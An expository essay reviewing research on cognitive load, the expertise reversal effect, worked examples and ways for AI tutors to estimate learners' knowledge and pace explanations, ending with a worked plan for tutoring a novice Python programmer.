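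*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing both accounts. People practised ten fraction problems, rated their mental effort, and then solved six more without help. Some practised without AI. The others had an AI assistant, either alone or with a reward, feedback meant to make them think about their own learning, or both. The feedback reduced how much work people handed to the assistant. The experiment varied people's reasons to think but not how much the assistant explained, so a version with both long and short explanations could test the two accounts together.

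## How prior knowledge changes the right amount of guidance

Whether people skim an explanation, struggle with it or learn from it depends partly on what they already know. A programming student who has never used a dictionary needs an explanation of how one works. A programmer who uses dictionaries every day may have to read the same explanation, without needing it, to find out whether it contains anything new. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps beginners can stop helping, or do harm, as people learn more about a subject.

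### Guidance that repeats what a learner knows

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes an experiment that he, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998. Trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without explanations written into them. At first, trainees who had the explanations scored 1.67 standard deviations higher on a test of how the circuits operate and 1.89 higher on a test of finding faults. After intensive training, trainees who saw only the diagrams did better instead, by 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations, and rated the material as easier. The samples were small, with 17 trainees in the first comparison and 30 in the later one.

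In Kalyuga's explanation, someone who knows a type of circuit has a schema that directs their attention to the parts that matter. A beginner has no such schema and would have to search by trial and error, so the written explanation provides this guidance instead. Once the trainee has her own schema, the text repeats guidance she already has. She can't easily skip it because it is inside the diagram, so she reads it, compares it with what she knows, and discards it. The text, which was part of what she had to learn as a beginner, is now extraneous load.

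This resembles the redundancy effect, except that the text repeats something in the learner's memory instead of something else on the page.

Load isn't the only possible explanation. McNamara and colleagues found in 1996 that extra explanations in a science text helped readers who knew little about the topic, while readers who knew more did better on problems and inferences with a sparser text. They suggested that knowledgeable readers think more actively when a text leaves gaps to fill, which is close to the offloading account. Kalyuga points out that experts in similar experiments rated the shorter versions as less demanding. This is only weak evidence for the load explanation, because filling a gap may not feel like work to someone who knows the subject.

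### How large the reversal is

Kalyuga collected effect sizes from many such comparisons. These four show how much they vary. Each figure is the advantage of the first method over the second, in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Less knowledgeable learners | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with text or alone (finding faults) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Studying solutions or solving problems (coordinate geometry) | 1.20 | −0.36 |
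| Studying solutions or solving problems (programming relay circuits) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Learning spreadsheets before mathematics or together with it | 1.47 | −0.30 |

In the relay-circuit experiment, the benefit of studying solutions shrank but did not reverse. Kalyuga says that such partial reversals, in which the difference is significant for only one kind of learner, are more common than full ones, so extra guidance often stops helping without becoming harmful.

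A learner can also be an expert on one task and a beginner on a slightly harder one. In a chemistry simulation that Kalyuga describes, pictures such as a burner to represent temperature hindered the more knowledgeable students when they had to consider two properties of a gas, but helped them when they had to consider three.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 experiments on how prior knowledge changes the effect of guidance. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers, reports that learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with high support, by 0.428 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support would do better than about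 69% of beginners with low support, but the average knowledgeable learner with high support would do better than only about 33% of knowledgeable learners with low support.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies were in primary schools. Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, reports that there were 5,924 participants and that helping novices mattered more than withholding help from experts. An AI tutor that has no information about a learner's knowledge should therefore lean towards more support, but only slightly, because the two figures are close.

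These averages don't show how much a person has to know before support stops helping. As Learning & the Brain notes, knowledge and support both vary by degrees, with no line between "low" and "high". A student in her third week of programming is probably a beginner by any standard, but the meta-analysis is little help in deciding how long a reply to a second-year student should be.

### Worked examples

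The strongest evidence that a lot of guidance can help beginners is the worked-example effect, in which they learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the problems themselves. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies, from primary school to university, and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations.

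This is a problem for a simple version of the offloading account, because a worked example does all the work for the student. That account also predicts that students learn more if they have to explain the steps to themselves, yet worked examples had a smaller effect when they came with prompts to do this. Overload could explain the difference, since a beginner still trying to follow the steps may have no capacity left to explain them. But the studies with prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard the problems were.

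Correct examples also worked better alone than alongside incorrect ones. A student comparing a right solution with a wrong one has more information to connect, though she may also just remember the wrong one.

### Total guidance and guidance at one moment

Given these results, giving less guidance can't be the general answer to overload. Beginners have the fewest schemas, so they need the most guidance but can take in the least at once. If the assistant only told the student to "use a dictionary", she would have to find out the rest by searching, which could put more load on her than a full explanation would.

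The answer may be to separate the total amount of guidance from the amount a learner has to handle at once. Suppose a dictionary involves 12 elements new to a student, and she can combine three at a time. A reply that makes her relate all 12 at once will overload her. If the assistant explains three and gives her time to combine them into a schema before explaining the next three, she can learn all 12 without exceeding her capacity. Explaining only three elements would also avoid overload, but she wouldn't understand dictionaries.

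The spreadsheet experiment in the table, by Clarke and colleagues in 2005, is unusually relevant to this claim because it compared students who learned to use spreadsheets before using them to learn mathematics with students who learned both together. Students who knew little about spreadsheets learned much more mathematics when the spreadsheet lessons came first, while those with more experience did slightly better when they learned both together. Ratings of load followed the same pattern. With only eight students in the less experienced group and 12 in the other, the exact effect sizes mean little, but the overload account predicts this pattern.

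In another set of experiments that Kalyuga reviews, Pollock and colleagues taught some learners the elements of a complex subject without the connections between them, then gave them the complete material. Other learners got the complete material both times. Beginners who started with the separate elements scored higher, by 0.86 and 1.13 standard deviations, on questions that required them to relate many elements. For learners who knew more, starting with the separate elements made no reliable difference.

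CoMeT, a recent AI tutor, gives a lot of help in total but little at a time. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 131 adults did three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered questions and wrote code on request, and another only asked questions. CoMeT dealt with one decision at a time, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. It first pointed to where the learner could find the answer. If the learner didn't use that help, it gave a hint, then a contrasting case, and finally the answer to that decision.

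CoMeT supplied finished pieces of work about twice as often as the unrestricted assistant, yet learners' reports of load did not differ. This fits the idea that people can cope with a lot of help if it comes in small portions. But learners' ratings may miss real differences in load. The comparison also covered help, load and frustration, so it doesn't show that people learned more from CoMeT.

### Estimating what a learner knows

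To give each learner the right amount of guidance, an AI has to estimate what they know. Few studies have shown that an AI can do this and that it helps. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Only 20 of the tutors kept an explicit estimate of the learner's state, such as which skills they had mastered, and 14 of those used it to choose what to do next. Nine studies combined both features with an explicit teaching method and a measured outcome.

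Without such a design, students seem to get a lot of help regardless of what they need. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used a five-level scale to rate how directly 14,637 AI replies helped 203 students in a university course. More than 95% of the replies were rated "Explaining" or "Solving".

An AI assistant can estimate people's knowledge from how they write, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, expected experts to write longer questions with more technical terms, as they had in earlier data. They then had people answer timed exam questions about a software product with help from an AI assistant. Novices often copied the exam's wording, so their questions averaged 20 words, compared with 11 for experts, and contained more jargon. An assistant that judged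 by these signs would have given the novices short, technical answers.

Li and colleagues estimated people's knowledge from their job roles and experience, then gave novices longer answers with examples and step-by-step directions. The 13 people in the analysis rated mental demand slightly higher with the personalised assistant than with the ordinary one (5.3 against 5.0), perhaps because they had only ten minutes for eight questions. When four of the novices later compared answers without time pressure, they preferred the personalised ones about 80% of the time. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but novices could plausibly find a detailed explanation too much when they are in a hurry and still welcome it when they have time to read it in parts.

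Typing patterns can improve estimates of a person's expertise. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) used a language model to estimate people's expertise on each question from its wording and the rhythm of their typing. Its estimates differed from people's own ratings by an average of 0.40 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 when it used only the wording. The best of the earlier methods they tested was off by 1.16. That is worse than always guessing "novice", which would be off by about 0.95 because people rated themselves as novices on about half of the 1,270 questions.

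ExPerT also used ten earlier questions from the same person, with that person's ratings, and did worse when the examples came from other people. New users, who are often beginners, are therefore the hardest case. The comparison with self-ratings is another weakness, because people can misjudge what they know. Adapting the replies raised satisfaction, but satisfaction is a poor measure of learning.

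A short test may be better than either method. Kalyuga and Sweller showed students a problem briefly and asked only for their first step towards a solution. Someone with a good schema skips several steps, while a beginner writes a small one or guesses. Scores correlated at up to 0.92 with those from longer tests, and the short tests took as little as a fifth of the time. When a 2004 algebra tutor used these tests to decide how much of each solution to show, students gained 0.46 standard deviations more than students whose lessons didn't adapt to them. Before explaining dictionaries, an AI assistant could similarly ask the programming student what she would change first.

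Tutoring systems can also update their estimate after every step. Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, used a standard method called Bayesian knowledge tracing to teach logic to university students. If L is the estimated probability that a student knows a rule, then after she uses it correctly,

new estimate = 0.9L / (0.9L + 0.3(1 − L))

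The 0.9 is the assumed chance that someone who knows the rule uses it correctly, and 0.3 is the chance that someone who doesn't know it gets it right anyway. The system then raises the estimate slightly to account for what she may have learned from the step. Five correct uses in a row raise the estimate from 1% to about 79%, and one mistake then lowers it to about 36%.

Students whose estimates were below those of past students got guided examples, in which they filled in missing reasons. The others got examples with errors to find and correct. On the final problems, students whose examples were chosen this way averaged 72.3 points, compared with 65.7 for students who got examples at random. Both groups got almost the same mix of examples overall, so the benefit seems to come from who got which example and when. But faster and shorter solutions also raised the score, and the groups didn't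 differ significantly in how accurately they used the rules.

A program trained by reinforcement learning chose the examples for a third group, and it hardly ever picked one with errors. These students averaged 72.5, so giving nearly everyone the more guided, error-free examples worked as well as matching examples to estimated knowledge.

Even a correct estimate of a learner's knowledge helps only if the AI can write for that level. *ELI-Why* (2025) reports that GPT-4's explanations for different education levels were often about equally complex. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) found that models from 2024 responded poorly to information about students' errors. Newer models may well do better at both.

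It is also unclear which explanations suit which learners. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) randomly gave 103 programmers a standard Python error message, a short AI version, or a longer AI version that also explained the likely cause and how to reason about it. Among novices, 42% fixed the program with the longer version, compared with 54% with the short version and 46% with the standard one. Experts did best with the longer version, at 90%, compared with 82% with the short version and 68% with the standard one. These results differ from what the expertise reversal effect would suggest, which is that the longer version should help novices most.

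The differences were not significant, and with 12 or 13 novices per version, one person changes a percentage by about eight points. But the pattern is consistent with novices needing the extra explanation and being unable to use it all at once. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that stronger learners need less explanation. In its exploratory results, people who started out better at a task learned from brief explanations by experts, while wordier ones by a language model taught people no more than they learned by themselves.

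## Ways of limiting overload and what each costs

If novices need a long explanation but can't use all of it at once, an AI tutor can spread it over several replies, shorten it, present it differently or wait for a better moment. All of these have drawbacks. For example, splitting an explanation can hide how its parts fit together, and shortening it may leave out the part a particular learner was missing.

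### One goal at a time

The most direct method is to teach the parts of a subject separately and combine them later, as Pollock, Chandler and Sweller did in *Assimilating complex information* (2002). Beginners taught in these two phases scored about one standard deviation higher on complex questions than beginners who saw everything from the start. The drawback is that learners spend the first phase carrying out steps without understanding why they work.

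Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction*, tried a similar method with 171 first-year accounting students. In one spreadsheet problem, students calculated how much material a company needed for a month's production. One group used separate cells to calculate an adjustment, then the production volume, then the material needed. The other group had to write a single formula in one cell, with no rough working. The more knowledgeable students learned more from the single formula, while the less knowledgeable did about equally well with either method.

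In an earlier experiment by Blayney's group, in 2010, beginners learned more from the separate cells, while the format made no significant difference to the other students. The 2010 students knew less to begin with, averaging 1.6 out of 5 on the same pretest, compared with 2.6 in the later experiment. Together, the two results suggest that splitting a problem helps only people who are new to it. But the separate cells also gave students somewhere to write down intermediate results, which could help beginners even if learning the parts first does not.

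Blayney and colleagues note that splitting adds a step, because learners still have to put the parts together. This step is harder when goals conflict. If the racing driver perfects her line before she works on braking later, she will have to relearn the line. Practising both from the start would give her more to handle, but she would discover the conflict sooner.

A pooled analysis of 37 studies on training for complex skills found that practising parts separately generally made people worse at the whole task if they had to perform the parts simultaneously, but not if the parts came one after another. The method therefore suits a programming student, who can repair a loop and then rename her variables, better than a driver, who steers and brakes at the same time.

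A compromise is to practise the whole task while concentrating on one part of it. *The Training of Complex Task Performance* (Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues, 1989) compared three ways of teaching 33 people to play Space Fortress, a demanding computer game. People who spent part of their training on separate sub-tasks scored highest. Those who always played the whole game, with instructions and feedback that emphasised one component, came second, ahead of people who simply played. This second group coped best when they had to do other tasks during the game. A driving coach could similarly let the driver complete full laps but comment only on her braking. She might improve more slowly, but she would be more likely to use what she learned despite the distractions of a race.

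### A short answer, with more on request

An assistant can reply in a sentence or two and put its reasons and further comments behind a button. The learner then decides how much to read, so the software doesn't have to estimate what she knows. But she has to recognise that she needs more and ask for it.

Many students don't ask for help when they need it. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) explains that researchers call this help avoidance, and that it includes skipping a question or writing down any answer. Some students fear that asking will make them look or feel stupid. Clicking a help button should carry less of that risk than raising a hand, but it doesn't help a student who hasn't noticed that she is confused.

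*Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a programming course in which 71 students (87%) made 673 requests for AI hints. They rated 146 of the hints unhelpful. They could then pass the request on to an instructor, but only nine students did, 16 times in all. Some of the others may have solved the problem anyway, or not wanted to wait for a person. Still, an AI tutor can't assume its short answer was enough just because a student doesn't ask for more help.

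Students who do ask may not ask about what they most need to learn. In *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025), the more competent students requested more hints. Only 8% of all requests were for hints on making a program more efficient, which were meant to build skills and did not improve grades. If the assistant hid its comment about the dictionary behind a button marked "speed", the programming student would probably never press it.

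People may also overlook explanations that don't look interesting. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), how much attention people paid to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. A student who wrongly believes she has understood the short answer has no reason to be surprised, so she may overlook the explanation.

*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of an AI's recommendations on very small screens. All of them improved people's understanding, but people took longer to act. Clearly structured explanations caused less than half the delay of unstructured text. People were less satisfied with a version that adapted when to show the structured explanation than with one that always showed it. On this evidence, designers should give an explanation a clear structure before they try hiding it. But the experiment measured reactions to recommendations,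 and it remains unclear whether people learn more when they have to open the details themselves.

One remedy is to show learners what they could ask for. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a system that displays the knowledge a problem requires and the kinds of help available, so that learners can make a specific request. Learners have to think about what they don't know, which may be useful in itself, but they also have more to read while they are stuck.

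### A limit on complexity

Designers can also set a limit on complexity in advance and make every explanation fit it, but they need a way to measure complexity. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposed one for charts that explain how an AI predicts something, such as the price of a house.

The simplest such chart has one bar for each feature of the house or its area, and the length of the bar is the number by which the model multiplies that feature. It is easy to read but often inaccurate, since an extra room may add more to the price of a small house than a large one. A generalised additive model is more flexible, because it draws a curve for every feature and adds up their effects:

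prediction = starting value + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

Each f is a curve that can rise, fall or level off. With 12 features, the reader has 12 graphs to study. COGAM combines the two. It keeps curves for some features, shows others as "lollipops" (thin bars with a dot at the end) and leaves out the rest.

Abdul and colleagues estimate the load of a chart by counting visual chunks. They cut a curve wherever it changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. The estimated load is proportional to

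C + αS + βL

where C is the number of chunks in all the curves, S is the number of graphs that show a straight line, and L is the number of lollipops. The weights α and β allow for the possibility that a straight line or a lollipop takes more or less effort than one chunk of a curve.

To find the weights, the researchers timed 305 people as they each memorized one of 27 versions of the chart. Each chunk of a curve added 0.039 to the logarithm of the reading time, each straight-line graph added 0.071, and each lollipop added 0.048. Dividing the straight-line figure by the curve figure gives an α of about 1.8, as Abdul and colleagues report. Dividing the lollipop figure by the curve figure gives a β of about 1.2, but they report 0.686, which is roughly the lollipop figure divided by the straight-line figure. The published weights therefore make lollipops look easier, relative to curves, than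 they were.

The calibration also gives little support to the idea that readers process curves in chunks. Among charts with the same number of graphs, those with more chunks took slightly less time to read. The number of graphs seems to have mattered more than how often the curves changed direction. The full equation, which also included people's age and how accurately they remembered the chart, explained only about a third of the variation in reading time. It could help a designer rank charts but can't predict how much a particular reader will manage.

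Once there is a score for load, software can search for charts that balance accuracy against load. It drops the features that are least useful for predicting the price, straightens curves that are already nearly straight, and smooths the rest. This produces many charts that vary in accuracy and estimated load. In two of the four datasets that Abdul and colleagues tried, some charts were about as accurate as the full set of curves and about as simple as the bars. In another dataset, simpler charts were generally less accurate.

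The researchers then chose one of the best compromises for house prices and tested it on people who had passed a chart-reading test. Each person studied one kind of chart and redrew parts of it from memory. With the chart visible again, they then answered "what if" questions, such as how much the price would change if one feature increased.

| Chart | Reading time | Memory of the chart | "What if" answers |
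|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bars | Shorter | Better | Least accurate |
| COGAM | Shorter | Better | In between |
| All curves | Longer | Worse | Most accurate |

The simpler charts were easier to remember but less useful for working out the effect of a change. Some people found that they had to do the arithmetic themselves with the lollipops but could read the answer off a curve. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*, calls this "load laundering", which means moving complexity from the screen into the user's head and counting the result as simplicity. He recommends checking whether people take less time, make fewer errors and reread less. Ratings of mental effort would not have shown the differences between these charts, because they were about the same in all three groups, averaging 5.8 out of 7.

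Only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the survey passed the chart-reading test, so a limit that suited them could still be too high for most people. Abdul and colleagues suggest extending their method to text by counting sentences or units of meaning. This would have the same problem that Chen and colleagues faced, because the number of elements depends on what the reader knows. An AI tutor could be limited to three new ideas per reply, but that number would be a guess.

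### Removing and grouping detail

Anyone who limits an explanation's length must still decide what to leave out. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) studied two ways of simplifying explanations by a program that reasons with explicit rules. In their example, the program decides that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the collection has spiky leaves, the program can remove that condition. It can also group "water" and "mud" into one condition, since both lead to the same conclusion. A formal test checks that the simplified rules give the same results as the originals for every flower in the collection.

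Saribatur and colleagues had 99 participants learn to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations of why they belonged to a category, then classified six new examples without explanations. The explanations were either full, grouped, stripped of irrelevant details, or both grouped and stripped. The researchers measured understanding by how many answers were correct, and effort by how long people took to answer.

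Grouping improved accuracy, both alone (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People who got both changes answered faster than those with full explanations (p = 0.018) and those with grouping alone (p = 0.017). Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping helps people understand and removal saves effort. The claim about removal is less secure, because people who got removal alone were not significantly faster than people with full explanations. The removal-only group may have had just 15 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

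People no longer had the explanations when they answered, so the faster ones had probably learned a rule with fewer conditions to check. They didn't seem to be rushing, since they were also more accurate than people who had received full explanations. This makes it a better test than one that measures only reading speed.

The results don't show this drawback, because the test used only cases from the collection that determined which details were irrelevant. Someone who never hears about spiky leaves will get every flower in that collection right, but will wrongly expect a scent from a smooth-leaved flower outside it. Similarly, if every username in a student's list is different, an AI assistant could leave out that a dictionary holds only one entry for each key. Her program would work, but if she later used a dictionary to look people up by surname, the second Smith would replace the first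 and she wouldn't know why.

### Text, slides and speech

An AI tutor can also keep the same content but present it differently. A picture can be more exact than words, as the driving coach's projected line was, and spoken comments leave the learner's eyes free for a diagram. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines several of these methods.

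In the study, 197 students in the United States learned online about using words and pictures in teaching. They all took a test, did 13 practice activities with feedback, and took the same test again. One group got fixed comments written by experienced educators, with a link to a full set of lecture slides. The other group got short comments on their own answers, written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Below each of these comments, the system showed the most relevant slide and a button for a spoken explanation that added to the text instead of repeating it. It showed definitions of less important terms only when a student pointed at the terms.

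Students with the AI feedback rated their mental effort at 6.2 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the others (p = 0.0006), and found the feedback clearer and more specific. Both groups improved on the test. After the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, the kind of feedback explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation in test scores. Zhao and colleagues call the learning equivalent, but they only failed to find a difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that any difference must be small.

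Lower effort with similar learning is hard to explain with either account of why people learn little from AI. Students should have learned more if the educators' feedback had been overloading them, or less if lower effort meant they were thinking less. Perhaps both kinds of feedback were within students' capacity, and the AI version only saved them from hunting through slides. The comparison can't separate the effect of the slides and speech from that of the shorter, more personal comments, so it doesn't establish that mixing media reduced the effort. The final test also came within the same hour, too soon to show whether easier practice left weaker memories.

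The system also has practical drawbacks. Students typically waited about six seconds for comments on a written answer, and someone has to supply suitable slides. If the software picks the wrong slide, the student has to work out that it is irrelevant, which adds the kind of load the slide was supposed to remove.

### Waiting for a break

Good guidance can still come at a bad time. A driver who hears feedback on her gear changes in the middle of a corner has to keep steering while she listens, whereas on the next straight she would have more attention to spare.

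For students who use chat assistants, the best time for advice may be before the assistant answers. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, held a design workshop with 18 graduate students who used ChatGPT for programming or writing. A browser extension called ChatWise used a second layer of AI to read each message to ChatGPT and advise the student on how to approach the task, for instance by asking what they had already considered. The students then proposed improvements.

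Three students said they lost interest in the advice once ChatGPT had given them a ready-made solution. In 10 of the 17 storyboards students drew, the advice came while they were still writing their message. Students also complained that the advice covered part of the screen, broke their concentration or was too long. Yet some wanted to go back to it when planning their next message and found it had disappeared. The students' proposals included a small marker that expands on request, a separate area at the side of the screen, and a history of earlier advice.

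A history saves advice so that students can read it later if it arrives at a bad moment. They also don't have to remember it, which is the main difficulty with spoken guidance. But unread advice can pile up, and, as with any explanation on request, students have to decide to open the history.

Fan and colleagues' study shows what a few experienced users wanted, but it didn't measure learning or compare different timings. A larger survey, *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), also measured preferences. Of 330 students, 74% most wanted help when they were stuck partway through a problem, and 52% when they couldn't understand it. Two-thirds wanted hints that let them keep thinking. Someone who is stuck has already stopped working, so help at that point interrupts very little.

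If the assistant waits to give guidance, the learner may carry on with a mistake. By the time the student finishes and hears about the problem with the loop, she may have copied it into three other parts of the program. Waiting lowers the load at the time but can raise it later. The driver who gets advice on the straight has to remember what she did in the corner to make sense of it, then remember the advice until she reaches the corner again.

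### Withdrawing help

Withdrawing help gradually, which teachers call fading, keeps guidance from becoming redundant as a student's knowledge grows. A tutor might first show a complete solution, then one with the last step missing, then one with two steps missing, until the student solves the whole problem. Each gap is small enough for the student to fill without a long search.

The accounting research supports part of this idea, that help should suit the learner. In a second experiment, Blayney and colleagues gave the separate cells to students with low pretest scores and the single formula to students with high scores. These students learned more than others who got one of the two formats at random. But the researchers chose each student's format once, at the start, so they did not test whether help should change during a lesson.

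Blayney and colleagues also describe a 2001 air traffic control experiment by Camp and others that tested adjusting tasks during training. Trainees learned more when a computer chose each task based on their performance, their reported effort or both than when everyone followed the same sequence from simple to complex. None of the three methods was significantly better than the others. Similarly, in the pooled analysis of 37 training studies, gradually raising the difficulty worked when the increases depended on the learner, but not when they came in fixed steps.

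Fading therefore requires repeated checks of what the learner knows, so that help ends at the right time, and these checks take up lesson time. With a chat assistant, the learner can also undo the fading by asking for the missing steps, perhaps from another assistant.

### The four comments again

The assistant's original reply to the programming student covered the loop, the variable names, the slow search and the printed password all at once. Published design advice isn't enough to settle how to divide them up, because much of it hasn't been tested for its effect on learning. For example, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, based ten principles for AI explanations on existing theory, work with six nurses and interviews with six AI experts. Some parts of a better reply can draw on tests with AI or on classroom research, and the rest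 depend on judgement.

The assistant could start with the loop and leave the dictionary for later. The student is three weeks into her course, and if she switched to a dictionary now, she would delete her mistake before understanding it. This order is a judgement call, and its drawback is that she will repair a loop she later throws away. If the program were printing real people's passwords, the assistant should warn her about that first, whatever the effect on the lesson.

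The assistant could put its comment beside line 14, where classroom research on split attention suggests the student will find it easiest to use. The comment might ask which account the loop checks last and explain how the loop's condition decides this, without giving the correction. Tests of AI assistance favor leaving the correction out, especially Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learned from explanations without recommendations. But people in that study chose between two meals, which is easier than repairing a loop. If the student is still stuck after two attempts (the number is a guess), the assistant should show her a complete solution to a similar problem, as the classroom research on worked examples recommends.

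A single line under the comment could list the topics of later advice, which are the password, the variable names and speed. The student can open any of it early, but she doesn't have to remember it. Naming the topics is a judgement based on how rarely students ask for help with efficiency and on what the students in Fan and colleagues' workshop wanted.

Once the program finds the last account, the student has reached a natural break and the assistant can raise the password. She can deal with it separately because it doesn't depend on how the loop works. The assistant can then turn to the variable names "a" and "x2" and give one rule that covers both, that a name should describe what it holds, instead of criticising each separately. Saribatur and colleagues' test supports grouping details like this, though its explanations came from a logic program, not a chat assistant. The choice of timing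 rests on judgement and on what students say they want.

The assistant should teach the dictionary in a separate lesson. Following the classroom research on isolated elements, the student could first store three accounts in a dictionary, then look one up, and only then rewrite her program. The assistant should then show both versions of the program side by side, so that she sees the connections she couldn't see in the earlier steps.

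For her next program, the assistant could ask her to check for all four kinds of problem herself, then comment only on what she missed. Classroom research supports reducing help as she learns, but it doesn't establish whether her second program is too soon. If she prints the passwords again, the assistant can repeat that comment. The whole sequence takes several sessions, whereas she could have read the original reply in a minute. If she leaves as soon as her program works, she will never get to the dictionary.
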